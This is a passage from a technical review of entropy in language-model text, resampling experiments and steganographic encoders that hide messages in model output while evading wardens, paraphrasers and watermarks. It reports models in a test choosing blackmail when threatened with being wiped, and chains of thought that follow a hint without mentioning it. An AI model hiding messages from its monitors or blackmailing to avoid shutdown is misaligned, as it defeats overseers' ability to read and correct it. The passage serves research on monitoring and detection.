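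### Stories, code and short answers

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) has the most useful figures for kinds of text other than mathematics. It reports a branching factor, which is 2 raised to the average entropy per token in bits. A branching factor of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The table converts these figures to bits and adds the other figures, assuming natural logarithms where the base is unclear.

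| Text | Average bits per token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, before instruction tuning | 2.02 | temperature 1, truncated |
| Stories, after instruction tuning | 1.12 | temperature 1, truncated |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | above 0.19 | temperature 1, full distribution |
| Worked answers to science questions, six models | 0.30 to 0.43 | temperature 0.6, truncated |
| Code for graphics processors, two models | 0.08 to 0.35 | full distribution |

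"Truncated" means the program kept only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach 90% of the probability. This lowers the measured entropy. For example, the verdict in the patch review would have zero measured entropy, because "approve" alone reaches 90%.

At these rates, a thousand tokens of a tuned model's story contain about 1,100 bits, and a thousand tokens of code contain 80 to 350. The lower temperature accounts for part of the gap between stories and science answers. Tokens also vary in length. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that, with the same Qwen model, tokens average 3.92 characters in a collection of poetry and 4.67 in BBC news, so equal entropy per token would mean about 19% more entropy per character in the poetry.

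The code figures come from *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), which compares six ways of programming graphics processors. The figures are all for code that performs a single operation, yet the highest is more than four times the lowest, so a label such as "code" is too broad to predict how much entropy a text has. Low entropy also leaves little room for watermarks, which are statistical marks that identify text as machine-written.

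Researchers knew before large language models that code was unusually predictable. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports earlier findings that Java had 3 to 4 bits less entropy than English under simple models that predict each word from the few before it. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found the difference in many other languages, but also found that legal and technical English was repetitive in much the same way as code. Those studies measured how well a model predicts what people wrote, not the entropy of a model's own output.

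An average entropy for short factual answers would mean little, because the entropy depends on whether the model knows the fact. In Norelli and Bronstein's example, Llama 3 8B gave "Caesar" a probability above 95%, but for a more obscure name it might have split the probability among many candidates. The form of the answer also limits the entropy, to 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer and about 2.3 bits for a choice among five options. On questions of these types, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* that token entropy was lower in correct answers than in wrong ones, and lower when the prompt contained examples of worked reasoning.

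### What training does to entropy

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers tune it to follow instructions, usually by training it first on example responses and then on people's preferences between responses. Across several tasks, Yang, Li and Holtzman found that tuned models had a branching factor 2 to 5 times lower than their base models, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The difference was largest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could fall from 12 (about 3.6 bits) to 1.2 (about 0.26 bits). The opening word of a review might therefore hide much less information when a tuned model writes it than when its base model does.

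Fine-tuning on examples and preference training both contribute to the drop, and which contributes more depends on the model. In the models that produced the story figures, fine-tuning reduced the entropy from 2.02 bits to 1.23, and preference training then reduced it to 1.12. In the OLMo-2 family, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor more than preference training did in the 7-billion-parameter model, but less in the 13-billion-parameter model. A form of preference training that repeatedly collected judgements on the model's latest outputs preserved some of the variety.

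Part of the effect seems to come from a few stock words. Yang, Li and Holtzman let a 70-billion-parameter base model write responses, but had a small tuned model supply the next word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of the supplied words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. The researchers concluded that the base model already contained the predictable styles of response and that tuning mainly steers a model into them.

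Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers can instead increase entropy. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the tokens that started with the most entropy tended to gain the most, while the nearly forced ones barely changed. But their method includes a step that encourages exploration. When He and colleagues trained a model only on the low-entropy tokens of its successful attempts, its entropy collapsed. We therefore can't tell whether a model's outputs became more or less predictable just from knowing that it went through reinforcement learning.

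Model size affects entropy much less than tuning does. On the science questions, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the entropy from 0.43 bits to 0.39 in the Llama base models and from 0.39 to 0.36 in the tuned ones. Two models trained to write long chains of thought, one of each size, both had 0.30 bits. Tuning also had little effect on these questions, probably because the prompts included five worked examples, which showed even the base models how to answer.

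*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's entropy over its own text with its average surprisal on text written by people. The two would match in a well-calibrated model. On two sets of prose, the mismatch shrank as about the −0.05 power of model size, so a model ten times larger would have a mismatch only about 11% smaller. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and left the largest models more predictable than they should be.

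### Position, prompt and temperature

Yang, Li and Holtzman found that entropy usually falls as a response gets longer, even if the prompt is a string of random characters. To find out why, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones and let the model continue. The entropy jumped and then fell again. They concluded that models become more predictable by conditioning on their own earlier output. Unexpected news has a similar effect to the random tokens. In one test, a warehouse robot's plan was to carry a package down a corridor, and entropy tended to rise if the next message reported that a cart was blocking the way.

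However, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* cites earlier work in which entropy per token rose as the text grew longer. Yang, Li and Holtzman's truncation may explain the disagreement. Sampling from the full distribution occasionally produces a very unlikely token, which could disturb the text after it much as the random tokens did.

More detailed prompts do not reliably make the output more predictable. Extra context lowered the branching factor when models wrote news articles, but a longer list of banned words raised it in another task. Entropy measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the entropy of the same model's output with another.

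The temperature and the truncation rule matter most for base models. When Yang, Li and Holtzman raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped truncating, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model's score on the science questions fell from 78% to 63.5%. The score of the tuned version, which already put less probability on bad tokens, fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

### Models that outsiders cannot measure

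Most of these measurements come from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, because anyone who runs an open model can read its full distribution at every position. Many commercial services do not reveal the full distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek let programmers retrieve only some token probabilities. The paper groups all the missing tokens into a single category, "other", and reports that the resulting entropies are likely to be slight underestimates.

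The error could be larger than that. Suppose the listed tokens account for 98% of the probability. Treating the remaining tokens as a single outcome loses 2% of the entropy within that group, and the group's entropy could be up to 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The loss could reach 0.33 bits at one position, about the average entropy per token in a science answer. In practice the missing probability is probably concentrated on far fewer tokens, but someone who sees only the listed tokens cannot check.

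### High entropy does not mean high importance

As with the patch verdict, entropy alone does not separate choices that affect a decision from free ones. Many of the forks in mathematical reasoning could be free choices, since "thus" and "so" often introduce the same next step. Entropy alone also cannot identify the tokens involved in planning a solution.

Comments in computer code are another example. They explain the program to human readers, and the computer ignores them. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested whether high token entropy could predict which of Qwen3-14B's programs would fail, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Entropy in the code itself scored 0.716, but entropy in the comments scored 0.375, so programs with higher-entropy comments were more likely to work. Entropy across all tokens scored 0.728, slightly better than the code alone, so the comments held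 some information about whether the program worked.

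## Which choices change the result

Entropy shows where a model could have written something else. To find out whether that would have changed the result, an experimenter can make the model choose differently at that point and then continue the text. Researchers call this resampling.

### Choosing differently and counting the results

The experimenter stops a text at some position, adds a token the model might have chosen there, and has the model finish it many times with fresh random draws. After doing the same for the other likely tokens, the experimenter compares how often each token led to each final answer.

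For the patch review, the counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Choice | Continuations | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall" as the opening | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| "Broadly" as the opening | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| "Short" as the description | 100 | 91 | 9 |
| "Brief" as the description | 100 | 89 | 11 |

Chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 5. The gap of 20 between the openings is therefore good evidence that the opening affects the verdict, while the gap of 2 between the synonyms could easily be chance. But the small gap does not prove that the synonym is a free choice. If "brief" really raised the rejection rate from 10% to 12%, the experimenter would need about 2,000 continuations from each word before the difference reached twice its usual chance variation. Resampling can show that a choice matters, but it cannot rule out a small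 effect from a choice that seems free.

Many papers express the difference between two sets of results as a relative entropy, which is 0.22 bits for the verdicts after "Broadly" compared with those after "Overall". Another measure is the amount of information the opening gives about the verdict, which is about 0.04 bits if the other two openings behave like "Overall". The opening has 2 bits of entropy, so nearly all of its uncertainty is about wording.

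### Grouping the results by meaning

Two verdicts are easy to count, but free-text answers first have to be grouped by meaning, as in the calculation of semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and had a language model compare each new answer with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matched none of them started a new group. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the ten answers. Nine approvals and one rejection would give an estimated meaning entropy of 0.47 bits, which is correct for the patch review.

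Ten samples can miss a rare meaning, though. There is a 35% chance that ten reviews contain no rejection, in which case the estimate is zero. Ten samples also cannot give an estimate above 3.3 bits, however many meanings are possible.

Another version of the method uses the model's token probabilities but averages their logarithms over the length of each answer, so that long answers do not look more uncertain. This works for ranking answers by how doubtful they are. It does not give the meaning entropy that limits how much hidden information can survive a paraphraser, because that entropy depends on the full probabilities, and the counting version comes closer to it.

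Treating a year and a full date as different answers is one grouping error. Another can come from comparing an answer only with the first member of a group, which assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This can fail for answers that are only roughly equivalent, and the groups then depend on the order of the answers. Long texts are also hard to group, because two of them may agree on some claims and differ on others. For their biographies, Farquhar and colleagues turned each of 150 claims into questions that the claim would answer, then sampled three new answers to each question. Low semantic entropy does not mean that an answer is right, since a model that always makes the same mistake scores zero.

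### Single tokens that change the answer

Semantic entropy measures the uncertainty of a whole output. Resampling from each position in the output shows where the answer becomes settled. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They generated one answer to a question and went back to every token in it. At each position they tried up to ten alternatives that the model gave a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers.

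In one question, the model had to name an American actress born on a particular day in 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia", the first name of another actress, Mia Sara, and nearly all the continuations from there gave the wrong answer. In a physics question, the model wrote a formula that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer. It then gave "9" a 54% probability of being the next digit and "8" a 29% probability, and answered 9.8.

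Some forks looked like only a difference in punctuation. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead, and both answers were wrong. A reader would probably have classed this as a free choice.

Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They looked for sudden changes in the likely answers over the course of the text the model wrote. They also estimated the chance that the model would reach the end without drawing an alternative that greatly shifted the likely answers. For a question with two possible answers, a shift counted as large if it moved each answer's probability by more than 42 percentage points.

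| Task | Texts with a sudden change | Average chance of avoiding a large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Simple coin-flip puzzles | 0% | 20% |
| Choosing between two story endings | 7% | 27% |
| School mathematics | 27% | 18% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 33% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 13% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |

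The coin-flip puzzles show why the two measures differ. The model's texts had no sudden changes, but the small chances of drawing a token that would divert the text added up over their length. The exact figures should be treated with caution because Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its probability. Likely continuations already appear more often in a sample, so after this weighting a few of the 30 can dominate the result.

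### Sentences that steer an argument

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences rather than single tokens in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

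For each sentence, the researchers compared the final answers of 100 continuations that kept it with those of 100 that started just before it. Many in the second group began with nearly the same sentence, so the researchers used only those whose new sentence had a different meaning, according to a program that scores how similar two sentences are.

Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In an older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. The answer depends on the calculation, but once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually do the calculation anyway.

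In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, declined over several sentences. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

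A model may bring up an idea again after the sentence expressing it is deleted. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the text. In their test scenario, a model manages a company's email and learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. They collected 20 chains of thought from each of four reasoning models, all leading to blackmail, and ran 100 continuations per sentence.

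When Macar and colleagues replaced each sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept that sentence's idea out entirely, plans for the blackmail stood out as important, while statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect (a relative entropy of 0.001 to 0.003). A sentence that reads like a motive can therefore make little difference to the decision. They do not take this as proof that self-preservation plays no part in the models' internal computations, which resampling cannot reveal.

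They also found that the replacement has to be something the model might have written. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other chains of thought had little effect. The models often ignored them or quickly wrote something that overrode them. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A test that inserts arbitrary text can therefore make an important choice look free.

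### How well entropy predicts consequences

Resampling every position takes a lot of computation, so it would help if entropy could be used to find the choices that change the result. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this on 500 mathematics problems. They generated one solution to each problem and chose five positions where entropy had risen sharply from the previous token and five where it had barely risen or had fallen. They then sampled 16 continuations from each position. On average, the 16 continuations produced about ten distinct final answers (63% of 16) after the sharp rises and seven or eight (47%) at the other positions.

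This supports entropy as a rough guide. But the model also resampled everything after each cut, including all the later forks, so a cut can produce many different answers even if the token there is irrelevant. Comparing the options at one position, as Bigelow and colleagues did, separates the effect of that choice from later uncertainty.

*EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided worked solutions into parts at high-entropy tokens. A small model then tried several times to finish each solution from the end of each part, and *EntroCoT* kept the solution for training only if the success rate never fell from one part to the next. Models trained on this data scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than models trained on data chosen with random cuts. However, the method also had a rule that spread the cuts out. Without that rule, high-entropy cuts did slightly better than random ones in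 two comparisons and worse in the other two, so entropy alone cannot explain the improvement.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), compared high-entropy tokens with planning tokens, which it defines as the tokens in phrases such as "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". To find these phrases, the researchers took phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and two models that also process images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MiMO-VL-7B.

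More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but under 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others affected only the phrasing. Planning tokens are a small share of the high-entropy group partly because they are rare. The two findings imply that they make up less than 6% of all tokens, so they would be less than a fifth of the group even if all of them belonged to it.

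The definition also relies on common phrases rather than resampling, so a token outside these planning phrases, such as the digit "9" in the physics question, can still decide the answer. Compared with the usual training method, giving planning tokens extra weight raised the Qwen3-4B base model's AIME 2024 score from 24.9% to 31.0%, but the Llama model's score went from 8.9% to 8.3%.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) splits the entropy at each position into three parts: whether to write a connective or formatting token, which one to write, and what to write otherwise. A position can have high entropy even when the content is nearly certain, for example when the model might write "wait" or "so" before continuing a calculation whose next number is already settled. In the paper's worked example, such a position has higher entropy than one with 16 times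 as much uncertainty about content. Connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the top fifth of tokens by entropy in models trained heavily on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, and 19% to 24% in related general-purpose models.

An experimenter still cannot assume that connectives are filler or that choices between them are free. In one reasoning model, the choice of connective carried 1.17 bits of information about the next content token. Some of that information may only reflect grammar, since different words naturally follow "however" and "so", and the next token may not affect the answer.

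Researchers also test the importance of tokens in a chain of thought by deleting them, but the results conflict. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which removing 80% of the low-entropy steps left accuracy unchanged on 50 problems, and another in which removing high-entropy tokens improved accuracy. The paper finds no consensus on whether high entropy marks real forks in the reasoning or only the model's uncertainty. Papamichalis and Ruane consider such tests flawed because the reasoning often states the answer before the end, and the model can copy it. Copying accounted for a quarter to a half of the accuracy they measured. Once they removed the restated answers, no method of scoring tokens did better than keeping a random continuous block.

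### Four kinds of position

Whether a position is uncertain is a separate question from whether it affects the result. A sender who wants to hide a message without changing the result would use positions that are uncertain but don't affect it.

| Position | Example | What another choice would change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and consequential | "Mia" or "Robin" in the actress question | the final answer |
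| Uncertain and inconsequential | "Okay" or "Alright" at the start of a chain of thought | only the wording |
| Confident and consequential | "approve" at 99.9% as the verdict on a patch | whether the patch is accepted |
| Confident and inconsequential | "this" at 99.9% before "patch", where "the" would also do | only the wording |

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) provides the second example, listing "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" as frequent low-probability tokens that are largely interchangeable. This judgement is about the words in general, and resampling could still reveal a text in which one of them changes the result, as it did with the parenthesis.

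Entropy is least useful for the confident verdict, which has only 0.011 bits. The inequality He and colleagues used bounds an average, and a rejection is too rare to affect that average much, so the inequality does not show that the verdict is unimportant. Bigelow and colleagues' method would never have tried "reject" here, because the probability of "reject" is below 5%.

Such a token can also look unimportant because the earlier text has already determined the result. Macar and colleagues studied a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own. When the model resampled the sentence, it nearly always reached the same conclusion. Forcing it to write "yes" would be a different experiment and could well change the answer.

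### What resampling misses

Bigelow and colleagues' method used about a million tokens per answer, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5. The sentence method can use about 30 million tokens on a single chain of thought, given 144 sentences and 100 continuations per sentence, averaging about 2,100 tokens each. Macar and colleagues call cost the main limitation of their approach and consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

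Testing one choice at a time can also miss effects that depend on several. Suppose a reviewer's two wording choices are each a coin toss, and the verdict is "approve" only if they match. Resampling from the first choice gives half approvals whichever word the experimenter picks, so the choice looks free. Resampling from the second makes that word alone seem to decide the verdict. The experimenter would have to vary both together, and a text with 100 open positions has 4,950 pairs to test. A hidden code could work this way, with one word determining how to read another.

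Effects can also be spread over a whole chain of thought. Macar and colleagues found 40 exam questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, and gave longer and longer portions of it to the same model without the hint. The wrong answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence causing the increase. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often on these questions when it had the hint.

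Finally, a choice is free only with respect to the results that someone has checked. Bigelow and colleagues recorded only which of two endings each story reached, so a story could move from a hotel to a spaceship without changing the recorded result. If the result is the behaviour of another model trained on the text, the important choices may be ones that no reader would notice, such as the divergence tokens studied in work on how traits pass between models.

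## How close real encoders come to the limit

A program that hides messages in a text can in principle use all of the text's entropy, including the choices that affect the answer, if it keeps every token at its usual probability. It does not have to identify which choices are free. The best programs now use nearly all of the entropy.

### Using fractions of a bit

Early programs wasted much of the entropy because they handled each token separately. A token with probability 0.3 has 1.74 bits of surprise, but a receiver who decodes it alone can extract only whole bits, so at most one. The waste is worst in predictable text, where a token like "Approve", with probability 0.9, has only 0.15 bits of surprise, which rounds down to zero. *Shifting-Merging* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can avoid most of this loss by carrying the fractions over from token to token. Ten tokens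 with probability 0.3 then yield 17 bits instead of 10.

*Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* avoids losing fractions of a bit by keeping a list of possible messages. Suppose the two prisoners start with 1,024 of them. For each message, they use their shared key to draw one of the four openings of the patch review at its usual rate, so about 256 messages get "Broadly". The sender writes the opening drawn for the real message. If it is "Broadly", the receiver crosses out the other 768 or so messages and has learned 2 bits. They do the same for the verdict, where "approve" cuts the list from 256 to about 230. This adds 0.15 bits towards identifying the message, though many candidates remain.

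The actual program keeps a list of up to about a million messages and adds a bit to each one whenever the list gets too short. At the end, 20 bits that both sides already know pick out the right message, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error. The paper compared the program with seven earlier ones on three models of about 7 billion parameters, with 1,000 texts for each combination. The table shows some of the results as hidden bits per token, followed by the share of the text's total surprise that those bits used.

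| Program | Mistral | Qwen2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discop | 0.41 (40%) | 0.74 (44%) | 0.34 (48%) |
| Meteor | 0.60 (63%) | 0.96 (59%) | 0.36 (54%) |
| Discop, with reordered tokens | 0.74 (80%) | 1.23 (85%) | 0.51 (77%) |
| SparSamp | 0.81 (87%) | 1.36 (91%) | 0.63 (93%) |
| List decoding | 0.79 (98%) | 1.60 (99%) | 0.67 (99%) |

On Mistral, SparSamp hid slightly more bits per token than list decoding but used a smaller share of the surprise in its texts. Its texts apparently happened to contain more surprise, so the share is a fairer measure of a program than bits per token.

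Low entropy also weakens the older programs' theoretical guarantees. Meteor's guaranteed minimum is half the entropy minus half a bit, so it drops to zero when the text averages less than 1 bit of entropy per token.

### Rounding errors

Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, also use practically all the entropy by treating the whole message as one number. A 16-bit message is a number from 0 to 65,535. The program divides this range among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, writes the token whose part contains the number, and divides that part again for the next token. It stops when the remaining part contains only one number. The receiver recovers that number by following the same divisions.

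The divisions rarely give whole numbers. A token with probability 0.65 should get 42,598.4 of the 65,536 numbers, but it gets 42,599. The errors grow as the range narrows. When only ten numbers are left, the token can have six or seven of them, so its probability becomes 0.6 or 0.7. Yan and Murawaki avoid this by shifting the number at every token by a new random amount that both sides can compute from their key. The shifted number can fall anywhere in the range, including between whole numbers, so each token keeps its exact probability.

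Small errors matter because they add up. An older method called arithmetic coding used 99.8% of the entropy of GPT-2, but with an average divergence of about 0.002 bits per token, or about 2 bits over 1,000 tokens. The formula in Filler's dissertation implies that a warden who never accuses an innocent sender could then miss as few as a quarter of the texts with hidden messages.

Yan and Murawaki had three models continue snippets of web text and hid 128 random bits in each continuation. The program hid 5.9 bits per token with GPT-2, 4.7 with the larger OPT-1.3b and 3.6 with Llama 2 7B, or between 100.0% and 101.4% of the entropy. The entropy bound applies to averages, so the figures above 100% do not break it. Yan and Murawaki attribute them to the limited number of samples. For messages of 8,192 bits (one kilobyte), the figure for Llama 2 was 100.04%. Hiding a message that long took about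 three minutes because the program needs very precise arithmetic.

These guarantees cover the choice of tokens but not the decision to stop. Yan and colleagues note that experimental programs usually stop as soon as they have hidden the whole message, which leaves the text obviously cut off. A careful sender would let the model finish the text normally.

### When the receiver sees different tokens

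The receiver sees only characters and has to divide them into tokens again. If the sender's program wrote "any" and then "thing", the receiver's software may read "anything" as a single token. The receiver then computes different probabilities than the sender did, and can decode everything after that point incorrectly.

In *ReTokSync*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 1% of tokens cause such a mismatch, but one is enough to ruin a message. If one token in 200 caused a mismatch, about 61% of 100-token texts would have none, compared with fewer than 1% of 1,000-token texts.

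Some programs solve the problem by never writing the ambiguous tokens, but this changes the distribution and makes the text easier to detect. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) introduced SyncPool, which leaves the distribution unchanged. It puts tokens that could be confused, such as "any" and "anything", into one group. The message determines the group, and a random number that both sides can compute determines the token within it. The receiver only needs to recognize the group, but the choice within the group can't carry part of the message.

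Preventing mismatches can remove most of the capacity. Wang and colleagues tested SyncPool on Llama 3.1 8B against Discop, which does nothing about mismatches. When the model chose among its 32 most likely tokens, SyncPool hid 1.68 bits per token and Discop hid 2.28. With 512 tokens to choose from, Discop hid 3.50 bits but SyncPool hid only 0.53, because more of the tokens could be confused with one another. Yan and colleagues report that SyncPool's capacity drops to zero if it has to use the whole vocabulary. The loss was much smaller in Chinese text from Qwen3-8B, where, also with 512 tokens, SyncPool hid 2.24 bits per token and Discop hid 2.77.

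Ambiguous tokens still make hidden messages harder to decode, but newer methods avoid most of this loss of capacity. After each token, Wang and colleagues' program checks how the receiver would split the text so far into tokens. If there is a mismatch, it continues from the receiver's version, so only a few bits are wrong. It hid as much as Discop in both languages, with at most 0.2% of the bits wrong. The sender can correct these bits in a later text using SyncPool, which takes up around 1% of the payload or less. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* keeps SyncPool's groups but uses some of the entropy within them for the message, and reports capacities close to the theoretical maximum on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

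### A text inside another of the same length

Norelli and Bronstein hid whole texts inside other texts with the same number of tokens. Their program goes through the original text and records how highly a model ranks each token among the possible continuations. If the first token is the model's third choice, it records a 3. The model then writes a new text from a secret prompt, and the program picks each token by the recorded rank instead of at random, so the new text also starts with the model's third choice. Anyone with the prompt and the model can recover the ranks and rebuild the original. In one example, an attack on Julius Caesar was hidden in a recipe for roast boar.

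A hidden text can be as long as the text that hides it without breaking the entropy bound, because ordinary prose contains far less information than its length implies. A sequence of 85 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would contain about 1,400 bits. The same number of tokens of prose would contain only about 300 if each had 3.5 bits, about the average for Llama 2 in Yan and Murawaki's tests. A second piece of prose with the same entropy has room for those 300 bits. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a string of random characters instead, the ranks were high and the new text was gibberish.

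The method also changes the distribution of the text. In an article from the *Economist*, about 40% of the tokens were the model's first choice. A new text that has to follow ranks like these gets the first choice only about 40% of the time, even after "Gaius Julius", where a model would write "Caesar" more than 95% of the time. This makes the new text less probable than the original. The sample text in praise of Caesar includes the ungrammatical clause "He should in no way been killed."

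Norelli and Bronstein compared 300 of these texts with 1,000 real Reddit posts, all 85 tokens long. Llama 3 8B gave the hidden-message texts probabilities within the range for real posts, but on average lower than those of the original texts hidden in them. The method would therefore pass a filter that accepts any text about as plausible as a Reddit post, but it offers no protection from a warden who knows the model's normal frequencies.

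A program that preserves the distribution could hide the same 300 bits, but the length of the new text would depend on the model writing it. In the list-decoding tests, Llama 3's output could carry 0.67 bits per token. At that rate, hiding an 85-token original would take about 450 tokens of new text.

### Training a model to hide messages

All these programs work outside the model and control how it samples tokens. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, built the encoder into the model instead. The researchers added a few layers to a language model and trained only those to approximate a minimum-entropy coupling, the most efficient kind of perfectly secure scheme. The trained model hid random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token, so each secret took about 70 tokens.

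The paper uses the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how detectable the messages were. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random text with a hidden message higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier that read only the text scored 0.62, so the training came fairly close to perfect secrecy. A warden who saw many texts from the same sender would do better. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, averaging them over 20 texts would raise the AUC to about 0.91.

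A classifier that read the model's output scores for every possible token reached an AUC of 1.00. The theory predicts this for a sender that does not control the random draws. An outside program does control them, so it can leave the scores unchanged.

The trained model is also less accurate than the outside programs. The receiver got 12.8% of the bits wrong even when the text was unaltered. If the errors are independent, correcting them would use up more than half of the 1.8 bits, leaving about 0.8 bits per token. When another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, paraphrased the texts, the error rate across 13 paraphrasing instructions rose to 48.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. If these errors are also independent, the paraphrased text kept less than a tenth of a bit of information about each 128-bit secret.

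The researchers also combined the encoder with a trained component that picks out secrets from the model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it in advance. They built this as a test case for people who develop monitors, and it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

### Watermarks

Watermarks, which identify text as machine-written, also depend on entropy. In a common design, the program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to choose a random half of the vocabulary to favour at each position. It slightly raises the scores of those tokens before drawing the next token. Someone with the key can later count the favoured tokens, which make up about half of unmarked text and usually more of marked text.

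Suppose the program adds 2 to the score of each favoured token, which multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. If two of the four openings of the patch review are favoured, their combined probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if a nearly forced token has a probability of 99.9% and the program favours the alternative, the alternative's probability only rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. This barely strengthens the watermark, and it makes what is probably a mistake seven times as common. One such mistake can stop computer code from working.

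Suppose a piece of code has 200 tokens, of which 40 are as open as those at the start of the review and 160 are forced. The watermark produces about 115 favoured tokens instead of the usual 100, but about one unmarked text in 50 would also reach 115. If the detector counts only the 40 open positions, it finds about 35 favoured tokens instead of 20, a count that fewer than one unmarked text in a million would reach.

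Lee and colleagues (2023) apply this idea in *Who Wrote this Code?* with a watermark that changes and counts only tokens whose entropy is above a threshold. They found that it damaged code less and was easier to detect than a watermark applied everywhere. However, the detector needs a language model as well as the key, because it has to estimate the entropy at each position.

Code that holds only a weak watermark can still carry hidden messages. Even the most predictable code for graphics processors had about 80 bits of entropy in 1,000 tokens. A watermark of this kind uses only a small part of that entropy, and its detector usually doesn't have the prompt. A sender and receiver who share the prompt and the model could use nearly all of the entropy.

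### Less room per token, but more tokens

The table shows how many tokens a sender would need to hide a 128-bit key at the rates researchers have measured.

| Model and text | Hidden bits per token | Tokens for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continuing web text | 5.93 | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B, continuing web text | 3.57 | 36 |
| Llama 3, following instructions | 0.67 | 190 |
| ChatGLM2-6B, short sentences | 0.18 | about 720 |

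The last row comes from *Semantic Steganography* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which suggests that more powerful models have lower entropy. A version of ChatGLM2-6B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which the paper describes as weaker, could hide 0.26 bits per token with the same method. Where only one continuation is right, a model that predicts text better does put more probability on it. But the rounding may just have added noise, and the rows of the table also differ in training, prompts and sampling settings. Instruction tuning probably explains more of the drop than capability does, since it affects entropy much more than model size does.

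A sender can hide more information by giving up perfect secrecy and distorting the model's distribution. *Relatively-Secure LLM-Based Steganography via Constrained Markov Decision Processes for High-Efficiency Embedding* (2025) replaces the model's probabilities with similar ones with higher entropy, while limiting the total deviation over the text.

Bai and colleagues let the hidden message determine which people, places or things a sentence mentions. They hid 28.5 bits per sentence with ChatGLM2-6B, compared with 2.6 for arithmetic coding. Most of the increase came from longer sentences, of about 72 tokens instead of 14. The rate per token only roughly doubled, to 0.40 bits.

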